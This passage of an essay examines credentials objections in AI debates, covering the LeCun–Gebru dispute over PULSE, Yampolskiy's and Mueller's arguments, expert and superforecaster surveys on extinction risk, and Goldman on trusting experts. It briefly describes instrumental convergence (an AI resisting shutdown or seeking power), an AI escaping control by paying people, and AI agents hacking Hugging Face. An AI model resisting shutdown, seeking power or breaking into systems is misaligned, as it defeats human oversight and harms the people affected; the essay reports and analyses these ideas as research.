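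LeCun then clarified that he had not meant that data were the only cause. If he had, he said, he would have written "*only* when data is biased". He listed five causes of social bias in AI systems: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, the objective it is trained to meet, and how people deploy it. He still thought data were now the main cause, because modern networks learn their own features, whereas engineers used to design them by hand, which introduced bias. In the case of PULSE, he said, the bias "clearly" came from the data.

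The original tweet was true but incomplete, and LeCun conceded Gebru's general point in his list. He was too confident about PULSE, because he had no evidence that ruled out the search as a cause of the bias. Even the Duke researchers had said only that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset" and that other factors were possible.

LeCun's example of Senegal is probably correct, but it also shows the limits of changing the data, since the program might then make white people look African. His remedy was to show the system equal numbers of each category of person during training. One researcher answered that this was "also an algorithmic choice", which makes it hard to separate the data from the algorithm.

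### Did the appeal to expertise come with an argument?

In her tweets, Gebru mostly gave a conclusion and told LeCun where to find the reasons. She recommended a tutorial she and a colleague had given for that year's CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. She also mentioned the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who had recently spoken at ICLR, a machine-learning conference of which LeCun was president. This is a reasonable way to argue in a tweet, because LeCun and anyone else could watch the tutorial and judge it, which they could not have done if she had only told him he was no expert.

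The tutorial's central message, as quoted by VentureBeat, was that fairness "is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", because it is also about society. That is a sound reason not to treat better data as a complete solution. If a police force uses facial recognition to follow members of a minority, making the system more accurate on their faces could make matters worse. But the message does not explain why PULSE gave Obama a white face. Pictures by Klingemann, an artist, were better evidence on that narrower question.

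Gebru also asked LeCun to listen to "people from marginalized communities". She was appealing to first-hand experience, which is valuable evidence of what biased systems do to people but does not help explain how a search algorithm works.

LeCun's clarification ran to 17 tweets and ended by asking for a discussion "in a non-emotional and rational manner". Many researchers found this condescending. The philosopher Shannon Vallor pointed out that he had lectured a specialist without asking her a single question. Gebru answered that she had better things to do, and LeCun said he was sad that she would not discuss the substance. He had discussed more of the technical detail on Twitter than she had. But according to VentureBeat's column, which is highly critical of him, he never appeared to engage with her research. (Whether this was also a case of testimonial injustice depends on why he didn't,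 which the tweets do not reveal.)

Onlookers tried to settle the dispute between LeCun and Gebru by ranking their expertise. One told LeCun that Gebru "IS the expert we all look up at". Another thought that if anyone was an expert on bias in machine learning, it was "Turing Award winner" LeCun. LeCun said that most readers of his thread were "not nearly as knowledgeable about these issues as she is".

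LeCun had said that bias was much more serious in a product than in an academic paper, and had suggested that engineers needed to be more careful than researchers. Deborah Raji, who later co-wrote the study of AI ethics courses, replied that he led an industrial laboratory that regularly tried to turn research into products, so he ought to know how researchers set norms for engineers. LeCun told The Verge that he had never denied this. Raji's objection was better than saying that he had no experience, because it specified what his experience should have taught him.

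The Duke researchers added a "model card" to their paper, a short document that reports a model's intended use and how well it works for different groups of people. Gebru had helped introduce the idea in 2019, so her field already had a practical precaution that the researchers had not taken with PULSE at first. LeCun apologised for the way he had communicated. He then left Twitter, asking people to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics.

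### Cement and emergency exits

AI safety researchers have a similar complaint about machine-learning researchers who do not fear a catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorts the sceptics into types and calls one of them the "Wrong Experts". He argues that most AI researchers specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, which does not make them experts in others, including safety. He compares them to someone who knows everything about cement but isn't necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits, although both subjects have a lot to do with buildings.

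The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that knowing how to make a thing is the same as knowing how to make it safe. But it assumes that AI safety researchers know about catastrophes the way fire engineers know about exits. Fire engineers have studied many fires, and they can hold a drill and time how long people take to leave. Nobody has yet observed an AI system that is more capable than people try to escape human control.

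Some disagreements about AI are technical. Yampolskiy's list of sceptical arguments includes the claims that current methods will not lead to human-level AI and that software is too complex for a system to keep improving itself. Machine-learning researchers are among the right people to ask about both.

Yampolskiy is even stricter about people outside AI. He says that public intellectuals' lack of formal training in the area should "significantly discount" their opinions. He points out that people with cancer listen to oncologists and ignore lawyers and business executives, but that in debates on AI safety the public considers the views of web developers and psychologists. By this standard, the public should also have discounted Yudkowsky, who began writing about the danger when hardly any formal training in AI safety existed.

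Yet in the same paper Yampolskiy rejects the objection that many leading safety researchers do not write code. He says people can understand the danger of a pandemic caused by biological weapons without working in a laboratory. That is true, but they need a virologist to tell them whether a particular mutation would make a virus more contagious, and people who have never trained a model sometimes need the same kind of help.

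### Gatekeeping by sceptics and by their critics

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) group sceptical arguments by the type of mistake they see in them. Under the heading "Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias", they put the claim that only a select few are qualified to judge AI and its risks, which they say "has no clear basis". One of their examples is LeCun, who was asked what would stop a superintelligent AI from removing its own safeguards and remarked that most of the people asking were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists".

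The computer scientist Peter Bentley thinks the opinions that matter are those of the people who build and test AI products. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, citing Ballantyne, call this epistemic trespassing, or making judgements outside one's own field, and reply that "computer scientists and engineers are not automatically AI Safety experts". They make this reply a few paragraphs after accusing sceptics of gatekeeping.

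Most of this is consistent. They hold that a person can judge the risk without being a programmer, and that being a programmer is not enough to judge it. Both can be true, just as giving birth is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a good obstetrician. They object mainly to the word "only" in the sceptics' position, and recommend an "inclusive approach" to discussing risk.

But Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy do not always follow it. They suggest that when an AI researcher makes a claim about safety, experts in AI safety should evaluate it, and the researcher should become more or less confident according to their verdict. This gives safety experts much the same authority that Bentley claimed for engineers. A sceptic who thinks that AI safety rests on a mistake would not expect its practitioners to notice, and would also want to know how anyone established that they are experts. Ambartsoumean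 and Yampolskiy touch on this problem in a footnote, observing that astrology may well have experts although the validity of the whole subject is in dispute.

They are also inconsistent about authority. They dismiss deference to the qualified few, then add that some of the most qualified people are the most concerned. In the 2021 paper, Yampolskiy says it would not matter if most AI researchers were unworried, because "you don't get to vote on reality or truth". But he defines denial of AI risk as contradicting a "scientific consensus", and his evidence for a consensus includes open letters signed by thousands of practitioners. If those signatures are evidence of danger, their colleagues' lack of concern is some evidence against it.

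Neither paper is gatekeeping in the full sense, because both answer the sceptics' arguments, often at length. Yampolskiy, for instance, answers the suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI by saying that computer viruses are already a primitive kind of malevolent AI and that nobody can simply switch those off. He comes closest to gatekeeping with Maciej Cegłowski, the web developer he has in mind when he complains about non-experts. He answers one of Cegłowski's arguments but only names several others, such as the argument from emus, and calls them too weak to be worth describing.

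### What 111 experts had heard of

Yampolskiy also writes that a "sharp mind" could hardly study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. If so, the people who know that work best should be the most worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports a survey that bears on this prediction. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

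Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (10%). Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The list also included about 100 doctoral students and roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey.

Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". This table shows the percentage who said they had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it, the bottom two answers.

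| Concept | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment: making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (explained below) | 63% | 70% |
| Empirical risk minimisation: choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
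| Markov random fields: a way to model how many variables depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A machine that makes coffee and a machine that proves theorems would both fail if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. Both might also seek more money or computing power. The idea is central to the case for existential risk because it explains why a machine might resist people even if no one gave it a hostile goal.

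In the abstract, Field gives a different figure, writing that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, that 21% is the share who knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the remaining 16% must have known a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true figure is higher because some of the 63% had too.

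Even the correct figure may exaggerate the gap in knowledge, because Field asked about terms rather than ideas. Empirical risk minimisation describes what many machine-learning researchers do every day, yet 43% of respondents had little or no familiarity with the name. Some respondents probably knew the idea of instrumental convergence by another name or had thought of it themselves. Field reports that 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of them accepted something like the idea but had little or no familiarity with the term.

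The least worried respondents did tend to be the least familiar with the concepts. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (the correlation squared). Other comparisons look more striking. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AI, against 41% of the rest.

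Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. This is possible, but worry could just as easily come first. Somebody who fears that AI will escape human control has a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary, while somebody who finds the idea silly will read something else. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy themselves cite a version of this point. If people who reject the introductory arguments stop reading, those who reach the advanced ones will mostly be believers already. The believers will then notice that nearly everyone who knows the literature agrees with them, whether or not the literature is right.

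The recruitment makes the correlation still harder to interpret. People who join a fellowship on AI safety are usually worried about AI and learn the field's terms there. The sample apparently included only seven or eight of them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. By a rough calculation, if they knew instrumental convergence well, they could have produced most of the −0.23 correlation even if there was no relationship among the other respondents. Calculating the correlation for academics alone would be a better test.

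Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the same statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of the passages. If scepticism came mainly from ignorance of the arguments, one might expect Russell's passage to have changed opinions more. But it took only a few minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

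A sceptic could also use the survey against worried respondents, who were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts. If unfamiliarity with safety research explains scepticism, unfamiliarity with machine learning could explain fear. Field explains the worry differently, saying that these respondents are thinking more about future systems than present ones. That is sensible, and sceptics deserve an equally charitable explanation of their views.

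The low response rate could have biased the results in either direction. Field thinks that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, the typical machine-learning researcher would be even less familiar with the concepts than the survey suggests, and less likely to share the respondents' opinions, such as the view, held by 77% of them, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

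### Too alarmed instead of too calm

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks that computer scientists who fear extinction are too alarmed because they do not know enough about society, whereas Yampolskiy thinks that many computer scientists are too calm because they do not know enough about safety. In remarks that Georgia Tech published in January 2026, Mueller said that computer scientists are often poor judges of technology's social and political implications. He described them as "so focused on the AI's mechanisms" and so overwhelmed by its success that they are "not very good at placing it into a social and historical context".

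Ruha Benjamin had made much the same complaint to machine-learning researchers in the talk that Gebru recommended to LeCun, telling them that "computational depth without historic or sociological depth is superficial learning". Benjamin was talking about racial injustice and Mueller about exaggerated fears of extinction. Even if both are right about what computer scientists lack, that alone doesn't show whether computer scientists overestimate or underestimate a danger. That lack of knowledge would be a reason to discount LeCun's reassurances as well as Hinton's warnings.

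Mueller set out his own arguments in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), published by the Internet Governance Project, the institute he directs, summarises an earlier version. That version attributes three fallacies to people who predict doom: believing that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, crediting machines with human desires such as self-preservation, and assuming that superior calculation would bring unlimited power over physical resources and institutions.

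Mueller's knowledge of regulation is most useful when he discusses machines that do something other than what their designers wanted. In one video game, an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race learned to score more points by going round in circles. He says he has seen the same thing in many regulated industries, where clever people satisfy the rules and still do harm.

Mueller then says that when a machine goes wrong, "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem". Reprogramming the OpenAI agents after they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could not undo the break-in. The comparison with industry also suggests less confidence, because companies that profit from a loophole often hide what they are doing and resist attempts to close it, and regulators can take years to catch up. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that a capable machine might do the same. Whether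 engineers could correct such a machine in time is partly a technical question, so on this point Mueller himself needs help from another field.

Mueller also argues that a data centre alone would not let an AI system escape human control, because the system would also need robots, a power supply and other infrastructure. Yampolskiy had already answered a similar objection by saying that a system with internet access could pay people to act for it. Paying people would not give the system its own power station, but it might not need one while people kept the electricity on. How long they would do so is a question about institutions, which Mueller's training could help to answer.

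His argument is stronger when he recommends separate rules for separate uses of AI, such as copyright law for the collection of training data and drug regulators for medicine. Institutions already exist to handle these familiar problems, and he has studied information technology policy for four decades. According to Georgia Tech, he had never in that time seen a technology described as a harbinger of doom until AI. But in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that several new technologies, including nanotechnology, might lead to human extinction. One of the passages that Field gave to respondents came from Joy's widely read essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

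## Do credentials predict who is right about AI?

Mueller and Yampolskiy disagree about which training matters, but both assume that people with the right training judge AI's future more accurately than people without it. Most versions of the credentials objection depend on this assumption, and researchers have tested parts of it.

### When experience makes people accurate

Long experience doesn't always improve judgment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt confident in his judgments, then learned that they hardly predicted how the candidates performed. By contrast, the psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse before they could say why.

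In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting a practitioner's intuition. The situation must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what happens next, and the practitioner must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Interviewing would-be officers doesn't, because a soldier's later performance depends on a great deal that an interviewer can't see. They added that professionals are often expert at some parts of their job and not at others, and that they can't tell which from how confident they feel.

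Politics meets the conditions poorly. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. He collected and scored tens of thousands of their forecasts over about two decades. The experts were more accurate than undergraduates but less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. Specialists were no more accurate on their own region or subject than well-informed people from other fields were.

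Questions about AI vary widely in how well they meet the two conditions, as this rough classification shows.

| Question | How often do similar cases arise? | How soon does the forecaster learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change in training improve the model? | Daily | Hours to weeks |
| What will the best model score on a given test next year? | Many times a year | About a year |
| When will machines outperform people at every task? | Never before | Perhaps decades |
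| Will advanced AI cause human extinction? | Never before | Never, or too late to learn from it |

A machine-learning researcher's experience should help a great deal with the first question and somewhat with the second. No one, including researchers, has had the practice that would make their intuitions about the last two reliable. People can still reason well or badly about these questions, and technical knowledge can improve their reasoning, but years in the job don't guarantee that it will.

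### An error in a spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is the best-known attempt to compare experts' predictions about AI with other people's. It uses 257 predictions made since 1950 that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. They took the midpoint of any range, and they used the dates given for systems somewhat below or above human level without adjusting them. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgment, since they could mean a range or a deadline. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and that current predictions looked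 much like old ones that had already failed.

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, reported that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake in a spreadsheet, and they agreed. People had often cited their paper as evidence that AI researchers have no special insight into the future of AI.

AI Impacts reanalysed the predictions and found differences between groups. People working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. That could be because they knew more about it, or because people who think AGI is far away seldom choose to work on it. People who made public predictions also gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, so public statements are a poor sample of what experts think.

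Even without the error, the paper could not have shown that experts were as inaccurate as everyone else. Two groups can give similar dates and both be right. To compare the groups' accuracy, Armstrong and Sotala would have needed to know when human-level AI will arrive.

### What 2,778 AI authors expect

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to ask. The largest detailed survey of AI authors' views on extinction dates from October 2023 and was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues, 25 times as many as answered Field's survey. Researchers still treat it as the standard. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence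 at 10%* used it as the benchmark for human opinion.

Grace and colleagues, unlike Etzioni, asked about the danger itself. They asked all respondents a general question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

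| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| High-level machine intelligence, assuming it exists, has "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

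In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), answers to the first question averaged 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high estimates. Prominent people's estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy.

Some of the answers conflict. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction by AI from any cause, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Forecasts of timing varied even more with the wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. It is hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years if machines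 could already do every task better and more cheaply.

One would expect this sensitivity from people who have had no feedback on such questions. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors involved.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich complained that many of the survey's questions were written from the perspective of people who fear doom, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. The general question in the table included that assumption, but the three questions about extinction did not, and they produced similar or higher figures.

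Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply, and about 15% of those contacted did. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95% of people who started the survey finished it, and that it paid respondents in order to reduce this kind of bias. Its most persuasive evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction.

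This defends the sample well, but it weakens the number as expert testimony. Someone who has hardly considered whether AI could kill everyone is guessing, even if she has published at the best conferences. The same median among people who had thought about it more could mean that reflection confirms the guess, or that 5% is a convenient way to say "unlikely but possible". The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, found a case of the second among the public. Asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, people gave a median of 5%. When the format was "1 in X", with examples of other rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. AI researchers are probably more careful with numbers than the public, but few of them estimate tiny probabilities as part of their work.

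Senior and junior researchers gave similar estimates of how likely extremely bad outcomes were. If experience improved judgment on this question, one might expect their answers to differ, although both groups could have been right from the start.

Many AI researchers would raise a version of the credentials objection. Of the 671 who answered a question about other people's fears, 55% attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 54% of those who read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument, that an advanced AI gives "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", said it raised a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. A researcher can consistently hold both views by thinking that AI poses risks but that the public worries about the wrong ones.

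### Other surveys and other questions

A larger survey seems to contradict this one, but it asked a different question. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", reports asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" A person can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The UCL survey is better evidence of what researchers worry about unprompted, and Grace's is better evidence of how they answer when asked to consider extinction.

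Opinion may also have changed since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 39% preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can only roughly indicate a change.

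Survey results depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of about 50% before it began, ten times the median for AI authors.

### What "trust the experts" would mean

A listener who defers to AI authors still has to choose between their median estimate of 5% and their mean of 16%. Qualifications won't help her choose between Hinton and LeCun. One more professor's endorsement of a higher or lower figure shouldn't change her estimate much either, because many qualified people are already on each side of 10%.

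Deferring to the group as a whole still rules out being confident that extinction is impossible or nearly certain. A self-taught writer who puts the risk at 10% is well within the range of qualified opinion, so a critic can't reject the figure as one that only an outsider would believe. A writer who puts it at 99% can't cite the survey for support and needs a very good argument.

### Experts against skilled generalists

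In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Others were superforecasters, who had shown their skill on short-term questions but mostly had no special knowledge of these subjects. They made predictions, discussed them and tried to change one another's minds between June and October. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

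| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and pandemic experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument did little to close the gap.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what later happened in AI. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

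| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The domain experts did better on all four. On the Olympiad, Yudkowsky's minimum of 16% was better than either group's forecast.

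The likelihood ratios in the experts' favour were between about 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and a listener who had trusted both groups equally should strongly prefer the experts on AI progress. But the outcomes are closely related, because language models improved faster than most people expected and this raised their results in all four cases. The evidence is therefore worth much less than 65 to 1, perhaps not much more than one of the ratios alone.

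On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the domain experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median prediction was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. One explanation for the results on both AI and climate is that specialists expect their own technology to advance quickly. That would have made their forecasts too optimistic about hydrogen but closer to the truth about AI, which did advance quickly. There are too few outcomes so far to tell whether the experts did better on AI because of this optimism or because they knew more about it.

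Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own domain were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So participants' knowledge or practice seemed to help, but a good forecasting record helped about as much as expertise in the subject.

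Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This resembles Tetlock's result, although the Institute notes that many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a much larger gain than choosing the better group would have given.

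### The newer panel

The Institute now runs regular surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts in August and September 2025 from 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes. It asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

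The experts disagreed widely, though all of them had met the Institute's standard for an expert. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30% or lower.

The panel's figures can also be misread. The Institute asked members what share of the panel would later say that AI in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, and the first version of the report presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The Institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The average would also have been 23% if every member had been sure that progress would be slow but expected 23% of the panel to say it had been rapid.

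Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters resembling junior AI professionals, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This counts against the idea that people who fear catastrophe must also overestimate what AI will be able to do in the next year, though it doesn't show that they are right about catastrophe.

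The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by 2026 leading AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on its test of predictions about future events. But in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the typical answer from 241 language models to Grace's first extinction question was 10%, about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The models' question, unlike the superforecasters', included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline, and most of the 241 models were not the ones that matched superforecasters. The models were also trained on what people write about AI risk, so their estimates are not independent evidence of it. Still, the gap is another reason to doubt that skill at short-term forecasting leads to any particular view of extinction.

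### From test scores to extinction

The Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the others. The Institute calls this limited evidence. Only a few of the questions concerned AI, and luck would have greatly affected the accuracy scores, which tends to hide any correlation that exists.

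Being right about AI progress is also probably weak evidence of being right about AI risk. In Carlsmith's argument, forecasts of AI's abilities bear mainly on the first premise, that systems capable of taking power become possible and affordable. The superforecasters who assessed the argument in 2023 gave this premise 80%. If they had badly underestimated AI progress and should have said 100%, their overall estimate would rise only from 1% to 1.25%. They mostly doubted the later premises, and a model's score in mathematics is little evidence about those.

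Faster progress could still affect the later premises indirectly. If powerful systems arrive ten years earlier than expected, researchers have ten fewer years to learn how to control them, and governments have less time to write rules. Someone who was calm because she thought there was plenty of time should therefore become more worried when AI exceeds her forecasts. The same news should change her mind much less if she was calm because she expected people to respond well to early accidents.

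Estimates of extinction risk are almost impossible to score directly, even in retrospect. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity avoids that outcome through 2100, the superforecasters will have given its survival a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts 97%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, so survival would hardly distinguish between the two groups. But it would count heavily against someone who had put extinction by 2100 at 95%, because the superforecasters gave survival about 20 times the probability that person did.

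Forecasts of intermediate events are more useful, especially about whether people can understand and control AI systems. Grace and colleagues asked whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices, and 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The median respondent put the chance that any leading system in 2043 would take actions to gain power at less than even. Both answers bear on the danger more directly than a score in mathematics does, and researchers will be able to check them, although they may disagree about what counts as a true reason or an attempt to gain power.

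Some experts have also predicted lesser catastrophes with a near deadline. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of reaching 2030 with no catastrophe at all would be:

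0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15, or 15%

If none of the outcomes happens by 2030, that would therefore be some evidence that these experts were too alarmed. The evidence would be weaker than the 15% suggests, because the risks overlap and one cause could produce several of the outcomes or none. A $100 billion loss would support their forecasts, but it would be far less severe than extinction.

The tournament's next group of questions also resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts over the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 9 on how fast AI would advance, but whether anyone can control AI will remain a separate question.

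## How to tell fair criticism from gatekeeping

Nobody will know for decades whose forecasts of extinction were right, but readers can judge a credentials objection as soon as they hear it. Five questions help:

- Does the speaker rely on the audience's trust, or offer an argument that it can check?
- Does the critic name the missing competence, and an error that it caused?
- Would the critic apply the same standard to allies?
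- Is there a qualification that the critic would accept?
- Does the critic go on to answer the argument?

An objection that does badly on these questions is unfair, but it is gatekeeping only if the critic can also keep the speaker out.

### What a novice has to go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) discusses how a novice who knows too little to settle a dispute between two experts can decide which one to trust. The novice can look at the two experts' arguments, degrees and posts, interests and biases, and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each. A critic who mentions only a missing degree uses only a small part of this evidence.

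Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence novices have about which experts to trust. Novices can check them even in subjects they don't understand, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be obvious to everyone later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Novices can eventually check forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the same way.

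Evidence about experts' interests can also be informative. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Such evidence helps less when both experts have something to gain, as Amodei and LeCun do.

Agreement among experts is harder to use than it looks. According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds something only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

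P(second agrees | first asserts it, true) > P(second agrees | first asserts it, false)

Suppose one expert is three times as likely to assert a claim when it is true as when it is false. If a second expert repeats 80% of the first's claims, regardless of whether they are true, the repetition adds no evidence, and the likelihood ratio for the pair is still 3. If the second expert instead endorses 80% of the first's true claims but only 40% of the false ones, the ratio rises to 6. So a long list of signatures, for or against the warnings about AI, is weaker evidence if most of the signatories took their opinions from the same few people.

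Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general. This seems right at least for followers who chose their leader carefully, because their choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

### Trust or argument

A speaker's credentials matter most when the audience has nothing else to go on, so the first step is to establish what else the speaker has offered. DiPaolo (2022) gives a further reason, arguing that trespassing is wrong because it abuses expert authority and neglects how vulnerable novices are to that authority. Linus Pauling's readers, for example, could not test his claims about vitamin C themselves, and his Nobel prizes encouraged them to believe him.

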